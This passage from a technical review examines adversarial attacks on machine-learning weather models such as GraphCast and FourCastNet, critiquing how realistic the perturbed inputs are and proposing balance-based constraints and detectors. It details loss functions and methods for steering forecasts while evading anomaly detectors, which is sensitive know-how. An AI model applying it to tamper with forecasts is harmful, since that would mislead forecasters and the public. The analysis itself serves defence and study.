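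In maps for Hurricane Irene, which moved up the US East Coast in August 2011, the optimiser's changes to the wind are relatively large and concentrated in small areas. Its changes to sea-level pressure and to the heights of the 300 and 500 hPa surfaces are generally smaller and smoother.

To check physical realism, Deng and colleagues compared the ranges of the perturbed fields in ten storm cases with the ranges in ERA5 for 285 tropical cyclones. Converted to common units, the results are:

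| Field | Range in ERA5 | Range after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Eastward or westward wind at 10 m | 0 to 36.4 m/s | 0 to 31.5 m/s |
| Northward or southward wind at 10 m | 0 to 36.7 m/s | 0 to 27.0 m/s |
| Sea-level pressure | 913 to 1,068 hPa | 932 to 1,051 hPa |
| Height of the 500 hPa surface | 4,416 to 6,028 m | 4,465 to 6,459 m |
| Height of the 300 hPa surface | 7,728 to 9,870 m | 7,778 to 10,644 m |

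The perturbed wind and pressure values stay within their natural ranges. The paper describes the heights as slightly outside theirs, but the excess is very large in meteorological terms. The highest perturbed value is 431 m above the natural maximum at 500 hPa and 774 m above it at 300 hPa. With ordinary surface pressure, a 500 hPa surface at 6,459 m would require the air below it to average about 40 °C. Deng and colleagues expect that a tighter limit on the size of the perturbation would correct this, which seems likely at least for keeping the heights within the natural range.

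Passing the check would still be weak evidence that a value is physically plausible, because the range is pooled over all places and dates. A sea-level pressure of 1,040 hPa would pass both over Siberia in January, where it is normal, and in the middle of a hurricane, where it is impossible.

### Could the wind and pressure changes balance?

A range check tests one variable at a time, so it cannot show whether the changes to pressure and wind are physically consistent with each other. The Irene maps do not settle the question either. Balanced wind depends on the slope of the height field, and taking a slope amplifies short waves, so balanced height changes are smoother than the accompanying wind changes and can be small. At 20° latitude, a 10 m/s wind wave 500 km long needs a height wave of only 4 m, or about half a hectopascal of surface pressure, although the tight curvature of a hurricane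 would increase that figure. Balance would therefore pair strong, localised wind changes with weak, smooth pressure changes, if the wind changes are mostly rotational.

However, the smoothness may have a simpler explanation. Cyc-Attack smooths the gradient of each variable with a Gaussian filter before using it, which would produce smooth changes whether or not they were balanced. Neither the smoothness nor the size of the changes can show which explanation is correct. Testing for balance would require computing a balance residual from the Irene perturbation, allowing for friction because the altered winds are those at 10 m.

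The case for balance is weak at upper levels. The paper lists five fields as subject to the attack: the two wind components at 10 m, sea-level pressure, and the geopotential at 300 and 500 hPa. The list does not include temperature or upper-level wind. If the attack left both unchanged, nothing could balance its height changes at 500 hPa. If the 500 hPa surface rose by 400 m with the surface pressure unchanged, the air below would have to warm by about 20 K, and the winds at 500 hPa would have to change to match the new slope. Without these adjustments, the perturbation would fail the hydrostatic and geostrophic tests wherever the height changes are large, even if they look smooth.

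### A detector that responds to patterns

Deng and colleagues also tried to detect the perturbed inputs with principal component analysis, which finds the spatial patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of maps. They derived these patterns from unaltered inputs, keeping enough to explain 95% of the variance of each variable. The detector measures how much of a new input the patterns do not reproduce. Unlike the variance test, it can distinguish a familiar pattern from an unfamiliar one of the same size.

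Unaltered inputs scored 0.83 on average, and inputs from Cyc-Attack scored 1.12. When the alarm threshold was set so that 95% of unaltered inputs fell below it, the detector caught 30% of the attacks. It caught 10% with the threshold at 98% and none at 99%. Giving more weight to the variables that attacks disturb most raised detection to 80% at the 95% threshold and 70% at the 98% threshold. These percentages come from only ten storms.

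The comparison with ALA, which takes Adam steps without Cyc-Attack's measures for keeping changes local and smooth, is more informative. ALA scored 165 and was always detected. Its perturbations were larger, averaging 0.43 standard deviations against Cyc-Attack's 0.05. Because the score depends on squared errors, this difference in size could make ALA's excess over the score of unaltered inputs about 75 times Cyc-Attack's. The excess was actually more than 500 times as large, which suggests that ALA's perturbations also looked less like natural weather patterns, as expected from Adam steps that leave noise across the whole map.

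The detector treats each variable separately, so a warm patch from one real analysis and a wind pattern from another would each look familiar, even if the two were physically inconsistent. Cyc-Attack's low score is therefore evidence that the patterns within each field are familiar, but not that the fields are in balance with each other.

Even with such large changes allowed, the attack could not put a storm just anywhere. For Hurricane Zeta in October 2020, it erased the original track. It reproduced the target track well enough to count as a success when the target lay on average 180 or 240 km from the original, but not at 480 or 755 km. Deng and colleagues suggest that altering two input states gives too little control over 38 forecast steps. GraphCast may also tend not to form a storm where the surrounding winds and moisture do not support one, which would be physically sensible. Running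 a physics-based model from the same altered states could show whether it also loses the original storm and fails to form the distant ones.

### Storms that lose their sharpness

Froelich and Engelke attacked the operational version of GraphCast at 0.25°, the finest grid in these three studies. They did so partly to see whether an optimised starting state could produce a realistic but stronger cyclone, which researchers could use to study events more extreme than any on record.

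The attacks steered the storms effectively, but the resulting cyclones lacked realistic gradients of temperature, geopotential and wind. A cyclone's strongest winds depend on a steep pressure gradient around its centre, so a forecast can put the storm where the attacker wants it and still misrepresent its danger. The attacks also worsened GraphCast's usual blurring, even in the version retrained for sharper forecasts.

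The extra blurring is indirect evidence about δ. If the perturbed state were as natural as an ordinary analysis, the forecast from it should be about as sharp as usual at the same lead time. A blurrier forecast may mean that the state was unlike those GraphCast was trained on, so the model produced something like an average of many possible outcomes. But the forecast may also be blurrier because the new track took the storm into surroundings where its development is harder to predict.

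To separate these explanations, one could look for ordinary forecasts, started from unaltered analyses, in which a storm follows a similar track through similar surroundings. If those storms are also unusually blurred, the track is responsible, but if they are sharp, the perturbed starting state is the more likely cause.

GenCast would not show the same blurring. It draws one possible outcome at a time instead of approximating their average, so it can produce a sharp storm even when the input leaves the outcome uncertain. The contrast between Amphan's convincing decay in GenCast and the blurred cyclones in GraphCast may therefore be due more to the models than to the perturbations. Froelich and Engelke presented their results as a poster in May 2026, and no full paper appears to have followed. Their abstract describes only the forecasts, so the scale and balance of the perturbations remain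 unknown.

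## Attacks that add smoothness or scale constraints

Two published attacks constrain the shape of δ as well as its size. WAAPO, by Arif and colleagues, penalises rough fields and confines the change to chosen variables and regions. FABLE, by Deng and colleagues, steers the change towards the finest scales of the grid. Both teams present their constraint as a form of realism, although penalising roughness and favouring the finest scales have nearly opposite effects on δ.

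### How FourCastNet responds to random noise

Arif and colleagues judge the size of their perturbations against random noise that FourCastNet is supposed to tolerate. *FourCastNet* (Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the model, describes forecasts made with this noise. Pathak and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise to every value of the starting state, with a standard deviation 0.3 times that of each variable, or about 6 K for 2 m temperature and 100 m for the height of the 500 hPa surface. The average of 100 such forecasts was slightly less accurate than the unperturbed forecast for the first two days, but became clearly more accurate after about 70 hours for 10 m wind and 100 hours for 500 hPa height.

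Arif and colleagues take this as a sign that FourCastNet is insensitive to small random changes, but the average of 100 forecasts is weak evidence for that, because if the noise shifts each forecast in its own random direction, averaging reduces the shift to a tenth. Pathak and colleagues note that single perturbed forecasts are typically less accurate than the unperturbed one.

Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025) later tested single forecasts in *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*. FourCastNetv2 is the SFNO model discussed earlier. The team added noise to all 73 of its variables and ran 30 forecasts of the September 2018 hurricane at each noise level. With noise of up to 10% of a standard deviation, the forecast track stayed about as accurate as without noise. The track error grew once the noise reached 20%, although even at 50% the forecast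 storm moved in roughly the right direction. The 30% noise that Pathak and colleagues used for the original FourCastNet would therefore lie outside the range that the newer version tolerates well.

These figures apply only to noise that averages to zero. When Lizerbram and colleagues gave the noise a mean of at least 2% of each variable's own mean, the forecasts became nonsensical within a few steps. They suspect the cause is the model's standardisation, which assumes a fixed mean for each variable. The offsets were also large, since 2% of the mean sea-level pressure is about 20 hPa, more than the variable's global standard deviation. Still, the result shows that a perfectly smooth change can do more damage than grid-scale noise.

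### The WAAPO loss

WAAPO stands for Weather Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation Optimization. Its experiments push FourCastNet's 24-hour forecast towards the weather of 120 hours after the start. In the notation used so far, the attack minimises

L(δ) = ‖F(x + δ) − y*‖² + Σₜₙ λ max(0, ‖zₜₙ‖∞ − εₙ) + Σₜₙ λ max(0, TV(zₜₙ) − τₙ)

where zₜₙ is the field of variable n at step t, beginning with the perturbed starting state, and ‖zₜₙ‖∞ is its largest absolute value. The weight λ is 0.01 for both penalties. TV is the total variation, usually computed as the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring grid points:

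TV(z) = Σᵢⱼ ( |zᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − zᵢⱼ| + |zᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − zᵢⱼ| )

After every step of the Adam optimiser, the algorithm sets δ to zero for all variables outside a chosen list (the channel mask) and at all grid points outside a chosen region (the spatial mask). Restricting the variables at first made the gradients explode, so Arif and colleagues also capped the gradient's size and adjusted the step size during optimisation.

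The loss contains no limit on δ itself. Both penalties apply to whole fields, and each is zero until a field exceeds its limit. The value limit εₙ is meant to be the largest value that the variable reaches anywhere in a five-day forecast, which is very loose because it ignores place and sign. The experiments start in January, when the coldest air near the ground is around −50 °C, or 2.6 standard deviations below the global mean. A limit on the absolute value would then also allow 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, about 60 °C. The limits listed in the paper, however, are puzzlingly small. For 19 of the 20 variables they are below 0.00001 standard deviations, so any real weather map would exceed them. The penalty can hardly matter in either case, because exceeding the limit by a full standard deviation adds only 0.01 to the loss, while the squared error is summed over 20.8 million values.

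The smoothness limit τₙ is the average total variation over the five-day forecast. For 2 m temperature it is about 27,900 in standardised units, or 0.6 K per grid point. Learned forecasts tend to lose detail with lead time, so the starting analysis may exceed this average before the attack begins. Any δ that erases natural detail would then lower the penalty. Much of the detail in 2 m temperature follows coastlines and mountains, so erasing it makes the map less realistic.

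### The visible patches

For the regional attack, Arif and colleagues used a rectangle of 200 by 300 grid points over South America, spanning 50° of longitude and 75° of latitude. Their maps show a clearly visible patch in this area without the smoothness penalty, and a more diffuse change that blends into its surroundings when the penalty is added. They regard this as evidence that the penalty makes the perturbation realistic and physically consistent.

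Total variation is an odd tool for removing edges, however, because a rise of 2 K contributes the same amount whether it happens between two neighbouring points or gradually over twenty. The Laplacian penalty of Vonich and Hakim, by contrast, squares local curvature and so strongly favours the gradual rise. Total variation does penalise repeated rising and falling. If the attack warmed the whole rectangle by an even 2 K, the sharp edge would be 1,000 grid steps long and would add at most about 100 to the total variation, or 0.3% of the limit. Random noise with a standard deviation of 2 K inside the same rectangle could add more than 10,000.

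The penalty may have made the patch less visible by reducing δ wherever it had little effect on the forecast, including near the edge. Some of the blockiness may also have come from the network, which reads the grid in small square blocks of, for example, 8 by 8 points. Comparing the spectra of δ with and without the penalty would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper shows only maps.

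### Larger than the noise

To show that the perturbations are small, Arif and colleagues divide the norm of δ by the norm of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The ratio is 0.105 for the regional attack and 0.565 for the attack that changes 2 m temperature over the whole globe. They conclude that both perturbations are smaller than noise the model tolerates.

According to the formula they give, the noise covers all 20 variables at all grid points. The attack changes only a fraction of those values, so the same total size means a much larger change in each of them:

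| | Single variable, whole globe | Single variable, South America |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio to noise in all values | 0.565 | 0.105 |
| Values changed | 1,038,240 | 60,000 |
| Ratio to noise in the changed values only | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Root-mean-square change in standard deviations | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Root-mean-square change in kelvins | 16 | 12 |

The last row uses a global standard deviation of 21 K for 2 m temperature, which Deng and colleagues give for ERA5. The South America column is based on the assumption that this attack also changed only 2 m temperature, as the description implies.

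Per value, the perturbations are at least twice as strong as the noise. Any forecaster would notice a change of 12 K or 16 K, and it would conflict with readings from thousands of weather stations. If the published ratios had counted only the noise in 2 m temperature, contrary to the formula, the changes would be 3.6 K for the global attack and 2.8 K for the regional one, still well above the 0.34 K spread of ERA5's ensemble at 850 hPa.

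The regional attack altered the forecast inside the rectangle, but even with changes of this size, the forecast temperatures there did not match the target. Arif and colleagues suggest that the network dilutes a local change by mixing information across the map.

### Changing only the temperature at 2 m

Arif and colleagues count it as a success that their attack on 2 m temperature left all correlated variables unchanged. This makes the attack harder to notice for someone who checks those variables, but it also breaks some relations between variables.

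The attack changes neither the winds nor the heights of the pressure surfaces, so δ trivially passes the geostrophic test, with a residual of zero.

Hydrostatic balance also holds if the changed layer is shallow. FourCastNet's state includes air temperature at 850 and 500 hPa, and neither changes. Warming the lowest 100 m of air by 12 K thickens that layer by only 4 m. If the warming extended through the lowest kilometre, the layer would thicken by 40 m, and the surface pressure or the heights above would have to change.

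A shallow layer 12 K warmer would not last, though. Suppose the temperature is 28 °C at the ground and 17 °C at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up. Raising the ground-level value to 40 °C makes temperature fall by 15 K per kilometre. Rising dry air cools by only 9.8 K per kilometre, so air from the ground would stay warmer than its surroundings and keep rising. On a sunny day, this overturning would soon spread the heat through a deep layer, where the hydrostatic mismatch is no longer small. Cooling the shallow layer by 12 K would leave it stable, with cold air under warm air. This arrangement is common on clear, calm nights but would be strange at midday in the tropics.

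The rectangle includes large areas of the Pacific and Atlantic, and air 2 m above the ocean rarely differs from the water temperature by more than a few kelvins. FourCastNet's inputs don't include sea surface temperature, so it can't directly detect a mismatch between air and water temperatures, but a forecasting centre could.

Over high ground, the change also makes the temperature inconsistent with two of FourCastNet's other inputs, surface pressure and sea-level pressure. Sea-level pressure there is calculated as the surface pressure plus the weight of an imaginary column of air reaching down to sea level. The column's temperature depends on the air near the ground. At 3,000 m in the Andes, with a surface pressure of 700 hPa, a column at 10 °C gives a sea-level pressure of 1,006 hPa, and a column 12 K warmer gives 991 hPa. If an attack raises the temperature this much and leaves both pressures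 unchanged, the mismatch is about 15 hPa, which a simple check on the input would find.

Arif and colleagues describe a more coherent strategy in their appendix, in which an attacker invents a storm by changing temperature, wind and pressure together, but their reported experiments do not include it. Comparing that attack with the temperature-only one at equal effect would show how much harder the attack becomes when the changes must be coherent.

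### FABLE and the three-dimensional Haar transform

Deng and colleagues approach the problem through wavelets, the short wave patterns introduced earlier. The Haar transform replaces two neighbouring values a and b with (a + b)/√2, which keeps what they have in common, and (a − b)/√2, which keeps their difference. FABLE applies this along time, longitude and latitude in turn. Each block of two time steps by two columns by two rows contains eight values, and the transform turns them into eight coefficients:

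C_f = (1/√8) Σ (−1)^(ξ₁n₁ + ξ₂n₂ + ξ₃n₃) X(n₁, n₂, n₃)

Here each n is 0 or 1 and marks a position in the block, and each ξ is 0 for a sum (L) or 1 for a difference (H). The label f lists the three L or H choices. LLL is the block's average, apart from a constant factor. HLL is the change from one time step to the next, averaged over the four locations. HHH measures variation that alternates in time and in both spatial directions. Coefficients with the same label form a sub-band.

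The attack adjusts these coefficients instead of the grid values, converts them back into an input and runs the model. It minimises

‖g(X′) − Y′‖₂ / √N + λ Σ_f ω_f ‖C′_f − C_f‖₂

in which g is the model, X′ the altered input, Y′ the target forecast, N the number of forecast values and λ = 10⁻⁶. The weight ω_f is 0.8 for sub-bands with one H, 0.5 for those with two and 0.2 for HHH, so the finest changes cost least. No value may change by more than 2.5 standard deviations, which for ERA5's 2 m temperature is 53 K.

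The paper is unclear about whether the attack can change LLL. It leaves this sub-band out of the penalty, which by itself would let the attack change LLL freely. But according to the discussion of running time, FABLE excludes perturbations of LLL, in which case δ must average to zero over every block. This matters because LLL holds all the structure that is broad in space and slow in time.

The term "high-frequency" can also mislead in two ways. The ERA5 experiments use a grid of 5.625°, or about 625 km at the equator, so even the shortest wave it can represent there is about 1,250 km long. That is the size of a weather system, so the results are weak evidence about grid-scale noise in a model with 28 km spacing. A sub-band such as HLL is high-frequency only in time, so a perturbation that warms the whole globe by 1 K at one step and cools it by 1 K at the next would fall entirely into HLL.

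### Moran's I and lagged autocorrelation

FABLE's measures of realism are the two introduced earlier. The score R_S is the average change in Moran's I, and R_T is the average change in lagged autocorrelation over all lags and locations. For a location with values xₜ and mean x̄, the autocorrelation at lag l is

ρ_l = Σₜ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₗ − x̄) / Σₜ (xₜ − x̄)²

Lower scores mean that the attack preserved more of the original autocorrelation.

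Moran's I depends heavily on how pairs of points are weighted. FABLE weights each pair by one over its distance, but there are far more distant pairs than close ones. For points spread evenly over the globe, pairs less than 1,000 km apart receive only about 8% of the total weight. The index therefore mostly reflects planetary-scale patterns, such as the contrast between warm tropics and cold poles, and hardly responds to differences between neighbouring points. The temporal score is weak at long lags because each series has only 12 values, so a correlation at lag 11 rests on a single pair.

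### What the two theorems establish

Deng and colleagues justify their preference for fine scales with two theorems about a one-dimensional series. The theorem on autocorrelation sets the same limit on the change to each coefficient. It also assumes that the absolute values of the difference coefficients add up to no more than those of the sum coefficients, which is normal for smooth weather data. Under these conditions, changing the difference coefficients can disturb the autocorrelations, summed over all lags, no more than changing the sum coefficients can.

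The proof derives an upper bound for each kind of change and compares the bounds. But the largest possible change can be smaller than its bound, so this comparison doesn't show which kind of change can be larger. The series 3, −1, −1, −1, scaled to unit variance, is a counterexample to the theorem. It satisfies the assumption because its sum and difference coefficients have equal absolute totals. When the change to each coefficient is capped at 0.1, changing the sums can shift the autocorrelations, as the proof defines them, by 0.857 in total, while changing the differences can shift them by 0.867. The violation is tiny and comes from an extreme case, and the theorem's conclusion is reasonable for a smooth series with small differences.

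Under the closeness theorem, changing the differences leaves the series closer to the original than changing the sums does, provided the change to the differences is smaller. This follows directly because the Haar transform preserves size. The autocorrelation theorem caps both changes equally, so they can be equally large, in which case changing the fine scales leaves the series no closer to the original.

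Both theorems compare changes by their size, not by their effect on the forecast. If a model damps fine detail, the attacker needs a larger fine-scale change to achieve the same result. This may remove the advantage, but only experiments can show whether it does.

### FABLE's results and their costs

The experiments cover four variables and two models. CLCRN, a graph-based network, forecasts daily temperature and precipitation at 1,320 places in North America. A modified FourCastNet forecasts two ERA5 variables at 2,048 places around the world. For temperature, the attacker asks for a forecast 9 to 10 K warmer or colder at a chosen place and time, tapering off around it. On ERA5 temperature, FABLE compares with ALA, which applies Adam directly to the grid values, as follows:

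| ERA5 2 m temperature | FABLE | ALA |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness (mean change per input value) | 0.0087 | 0.0207 |
| Error at the target | 3.05 | 0.63 |
| Error elsewhere | 21.6 | 14.5 |
| Change in Moran's I (R_S) | 0.0018 | 0.0019 |
| Change in lagged autocorrelation (R_T) | 0.029 | 0.074 |
| Isolation Forest detection (F1) | 0.77 | 0.78 |

FABLE changes the input less than half as much as ALA, by an average of 0.18 K against 0.44 K, and preserves temporal autocorrelation better, but its error at the target is almost five times as large. The target errors are sums in standardised units. If they cover nine grid cells and all 12 forecast steps, they amount to about 0.6 K per value for FABLE and 0.1 K for ALA, and to more if the target covers fewer steps. For this variable, FABLE also disturbs the forecast outside the target more than ALA does. The paper states that FABLE consistently disturbs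 it less, which is true for the other three variables.

FABLE is designed to preserve spatial realism, but it differs little from ALA on this measure. On North American temperature, FABLE does worse, changing Moran's I by 0.062 against ALA's 0.046. On precipitation it does better, at 0.019 against 0.035, but its target error of 69.4 is no better than the 69.0 from random noise. ALA reduced the error only to 63.0, so precipitation was hard to steer for every method.

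Isolation Forest is a standard anomaly detector that looks for inputs that a few random splits can separate from the rest. F1 combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, which are 95% and 65% for FABLE. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and altered inputs, the detector must have raised false alarms on about half of the clean ones, and a detector that flagged every input would score 0.67. The difference between 0.77 and 0.78 is therefore almost no evidence about stealth. A simpler detector based on principal components caught only 7% of FABLE's attacks and 9% of ALA's.

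A more revealing result comes from varying the penalty λ, which Deng and colleagues did for temperature in CLCRN:

| λ | Error at the target | Closeness | R_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.0301 | 0.146 |
| 10⁻⁶ (used in the main experiments) | 0.39 | 0.0135 | 0.064 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.46 | 0.0025 | 0.008 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.57 | 0.0006 | 0.001 |
| 10⁻³ | 2.05 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |

Raising the penalty weight from zero to 10⁻⁵ cuts the perturbation's mean absolute size by 92% but increases the target error by only 21%, so most of the unpenalised perturbation had little effect on that error. This is some of the best evidence from an actual attack that much of an optimised δ is unnecessary for producing the target forecast, although it comes from a small model with a single variable. It also suggests that FABLE's gains may come as much from penalising any change as from favouring fine scales. Runs with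 equal weights on all sub-bands, at several values of λ, would separate the two effects. Deng and colleagues did compare five sets of weights, and the set that most favoured fine scales gave the best closeness and autocorrelation but the poorest accuracy at the target.

### Two definitions of realism in conflict

WAAPO uses smoothness as its criterion for a realistic field. FABLE places its changes where they make a field rougher, and its criterion is preserved autocorrelation. Perturbations from either method can fail the other's criterion.

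A checkerboard perturbation to 2 m temperature that alternates between +0.18 K and −0.18 K on FourCastNet's 0.25° grid has the same average size as FABLE's changes to ERA5 temperature. It lowers Moran's I by less than 0.0001, compared with 0.0018 for FABLE's changes. But it also changes the difference between neighbouring points by 0.37 K, in alternating directions, which raises the total variation to 36,000 or more, at least 29% above WAAPO's limit of 27,900.

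A broad, smooth warming of 12 K that appears in only the last of 12 input states would add little to the total variation, because its slopes are gentle. But at a place where temperature normally has a standard deviation of 3 K and a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.6, the sudden jump would lower that autocorrelation to about 0.3. FABLE's average R_T on ERA5 temperature is a tenth of that change. WAAPO has no term for continuity in time. This doesn't matter for the original FourCastNet, which takes only one input state, but it would for GraphCast or GenCast, which take two.

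Deng and colleagues object that attacks confined to a patch, such as WAAPO, may introduce discontinuities at the patch's edge and so alter the autocorrelation.

A perturbation can pass both tests and still be physically impossible. Adding 20 hPa to the surface pressure everywhere and at every input time does not change total variation, Moran's I or lagged autocorrelation, because a constant offset cancels out of all three. But surface pressure is the weight of the air above, so the atmosphere would need 2% more air. An offset of this size, applied to all variables at once, made the forecasts of Lizerbram and colleagues diverge.

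### One variable at a time

Neither WAAPO's tests nor FABLE's compare one variable with another. WAAPO's could, since FourCastNet's state contains wind, height, pressure and temperature. FABLE's could not, even in principle, because CLCRN and the modified FourCastNet each take a history of a single variable and predict that same variable. One cannot compute a geostrophic or hydrostatic residual from a temperature input without winds or heights. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that physical consistency across variables remains a key challenge for extending the method.

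One of FABLE's four variables is total incident solar radiation, which ERA5 defines as the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere. It depends on the date, the time of day, the latitude and the Sun's output, not on the weather. FABLE nevertheless targets forecasts that are 3.1 to 3.9 million joules per square metre too high or too low over six hours. This is equivalent to 140 to 180 watts per square metre, more than a tenth of full sunlight in space. The attack changes Moran's I for this variable by only 0.0003, the smallest change among the four variables in the main comparison. A defender could still find every altered value by calculating the correct sunlight from an astronomical formula and subtracting it.

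## Constraining perturbations to balanced atmospheric states

Forecasting centres have to keep temperature, wind and pressure consistent with one another whenever they correct a starting state with new observations. Their main tool is the background error covariance matrix B. If e is the error of the background, the short forecast that assimilation corrects, then

B = ⟨e eᵀ⟩

where the angle brackets stand for an average over many forecasts. Each diagonal entry is the error variance of one value in the state, and every other entry is the covariance between two values. The quantity δᵀB⁻¹δ then measures how unusual a perturbation δ would be as a background error.

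### Two correlated grid points

Suppose that temperature errors at two neighbouring grid points each have a standard deviation of 1 K and a correlation of 0.9. For a perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) in kelvins,

δᵀB⁻¹δ = (δ₁² + δ₂² − 1.8 δ₁δ₂) / 0.19

Warming both points by 1 K gives 0.2/0.19, or about 1.05, while warming one by 1 K and cooling the other by 1 K gives 3.8/0.19, or 20. Both changes have the same mean square, so a limit on size alone would allow both or neither. But if the errors follow a normal distribution, (1, −1) is about 13,000 times less likely than (1, 1) and would have to shrink to (0.23, −0.23) to be equally likely.

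By the same arithmetic, grid-scale noise incurs a large penalty. In the earlier example of a field on a 1° grid, only 1% of the background error variance lies at wavelengths under 400 km. White noise with the same total variance has 69% of its variance at those wavelengths, so its δᵀB⁻¹δ is at least 47 times that of a typical background error. The noise would have to shrink to about a seventh of its amplitude to match the typical value.

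### Estimating B from forecast differences

Nobody can measure e directly, because the true state of the atmosphere is unknown. Fisher's *Background Error Covariance Modelling* reviews the substitutes. The most popular is the difference between two forecasts for the same time, one started 24 hours before the other. For example, forecasts started at noon on Monday and noon on Tuesday can both predict Wednesday noon, and they differ because of the observations assimilated in between. Averaging the products of such differences over many pairs of forecasts gives an estimate of B.

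This method is known to underestimate the error where observations are sparse, because little changes between the two starting times and so the forecasts agree. It also makes the correlations too broad, because its forecasts are longer than the one that supplies the background. A limit on δ based on this B would therefore be too strict over the remote oceans and would favour perturbations somewhat smoother than real background errors.

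In October 1999, ECMWF switched to running the whole assimilation system several times with different random changes to the inputs and taking the differences between the resulting backgrounds. These differences have the same correlations as background error but twice its variance. Fisher warns that if the system produces too many gravity waves, the new B will assign them a large variance, and later analyses may contain even more. An attacker limited by such a B could add unbalanced motion with little penalty.

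The full matrix B is too large to store. Holm (2023), in an ECMWF lecture also called *Background Error Covariance Modelling*, gives its size as about 10⁷ by 10⁷ entries, far more than the available forecasts could determine. Centres therefore build B from simpler operations, including a balance operator.

### From vorticity to temperature and pressure

Derber and Bouttier (1999), in *A reformulation of the background error covariance in the ECMWF global data assimilation system*, introduced the balance operator that ECMWF began using in 1997. It starts from the vorticity of an error field, because the rotating wind carries most of the balanced flow. A statistical fit converts vorticity ζ into a balanced geopotential P. Fisher notes that the fitted coefficients closely match those of the linear balance equation, which for a constant Coriolis parameter f is

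∇²P = fζ

For a wave, this makes the height change proportional to vorticity times the square of the wavelength. At 45° latitude, a vorticity wave with an amplitude of 10⁻⁵ per second comes with a height wave whose amplitude is 11 m if the wavelength is 2,000 km and 11 cm if it is 200 km.

Further fits derive the balanced parts of the divergence D, the temperature T and the surface pressure p_s from P, and whatever they leave unexplained becomes a separate variable:

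D = D_bal(P) + D_u

T = T_bal(P) + T_div(D_u) + T_u

The scheme treats surface pressure the same way as temperature. It assumes that ζ, D_u and the pair (T_u, p_su) are uncorrelated with one another, so only the balance operator links wind and mass. A perturbation built this way can still contain unbalanced temperature, but only in amounts typical of T_u.

Linear balance fails in tightly curved flow, as in the earlier hurricane example. In January 2003, ECMWF added a version of the nonlinear balance equation, which reduces to gradient wind balance around a circular storm. ECMWF linearises this equation about the background, so the same change in wind implies a different change in pressure inside a cyclone than outside it.

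### A penalty on the balance residual

Bannister describes imposing balance in data assimilation either by building it into the background error covariance matrix, B, or by adding a constraint to the cost function. ECMWF has used both methods. Its *IFS Documentation Cycle CY23r4* (2003) lists a cost-function term, J_c, that controls the amplitude of fast waves in the analysis.

An attack could include a similar term. With r_g and r_h for the geostrophic and hydrostatic residuals of δ, and s_g and s_h for their usual sizes in differences between analyses, it would minimise

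‖F(x + δ) − y*‖² + μ Σ [ (r_g/s_g)² + (r_h/s_h)² ]

where μ sets the strength of the penalty and the sum covers all places and levels. This discourages height changes without wind and warming without extra thickness. It does not limit scale, amplitude or location. A 1 m/s wind ripple 200 km long, with the 33 cm height ripple that balances it, has no geostrophic residual, and neither has a broad, straight jet stream shifted to a latitude where the day's observations rule it out. The geostrophic term also has to be switched off near the equator, which leaves the tropical winds unconstrained. And because this is a penalty and not a strict limit, the optimiser will accept a large residual wherever that changes the forecast enough.

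We can estimate how much a balance constraint weakens an attack by requiring exact balance. In a model with separate inputs for two wind components, temperature and geopotential, this leaves roughly one of the four fields free. If the model's gradient were unrelated to balance, about a quarter of its squared length would lie in the balanced directions, and a balanced attack would have about half the effect of an unconstrained attack of the same size. If the model responds mainly to balanced structures, the constraint would weaken the attack much less. Comparing the two attacks would therefore show how much the unconstrained one depended on imbalance.

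### A change of variables through the square root of B

Variational assimilation systems do not search for the correction δ itself. They write

δ = Lχ, with B = LLᵀ

and search for χ, whose elements are uncorrelated and have a variance of one. The limit δᵀB⁻¹δ ≤ ε² then becomes a limit on the length of χ. In the two-point example, one suitable L gives

δ₁ = χ₁ and δ₂ = 0.9 χ₁ + 0.44 χ₂

When χ₂ is zero, the second point warms or cools with the first. Warming both points by 1 K requires χ = (1, 0.23), while warming the first by 1 K and cooling the second by 1 K requires χ = (1, −4.4), a change of more than four standard deviations in χ₂.

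This constraint covers scale, size and balance together. It rules out strong grid-scale noise and large imbalances, but allows both in the amounts that background errors usually contain. Adam's nearly equal steps should then fill χ with noise instead of δ, and L would make that noise resemble an ordinary background error. The noise might still be inert, but a spectrum or balance test would no longer detect it.

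Let g again be the gradient of the attacker's score. The largest change that a small perturbation can make to the score under this limit is

ε √(gᵀBg)

The square root is the standard deviation of the same score under ordinary background errors. If these errors give the wind forecast for London a standard deviation of 2 m/s, a perturbation with ε = 3 can shift it by at most 6 m/s. An attack can therefore exploit a fault in the model only to the extent that ordinary errors also trigger it.

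The bound weakens quickly if ε can be as large as in a natural error. Suppose the score is the sum of 100 independent elements of χ. The elements of a natural error partly cancel, so the sum typically changes by about 10, which is one standard deviation. An attacker who sets every element to +1 changes it by 100, or ten standard deviations. Each element still has an ordinary amplitude, and δᵀB⁻¹δ is 100, exactly the average for a natural error. Only the agreement in sign is unnatural, and a test can detect that only by measuring the perturbation along g.

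B also describes average errors, so a B that is the same every day does not reflect which corrections suit today's weather. A normal distribution with covariance B permits negative humidity. The published forms of B are also incomplete. Melinc, Perkan and Zaplotnik (2025), in *A unified neural background-error covariance model for midlatitude and tropical atmospheric data assimilation*, point out that operational systems still lack the balances particular to the tropics, where heating drives much of the flow.

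### A learned prior

A neural network can learn which atmospheric states are likely without being given balance equations. Melinc and colleagues trained an autoencoder on ERA5 data from 1970 to 2014. Its encoder compresses 20 weather fields on a 1° grid, about 1.3 million values, into a latent vector of 12,100 numbers, and its decoder reconstructs the fields from that vector. Correcting the latent vector therefore changes all the fields together. Earlier work on a single field, *3D-Var Data Assimilation using a Variational Autoencoder* (2023), found that this kind of compression makes forecast errors closer to normally distributed and almost uncorrelated, so the background-error covariance matrix B becomes nearly diagonal.

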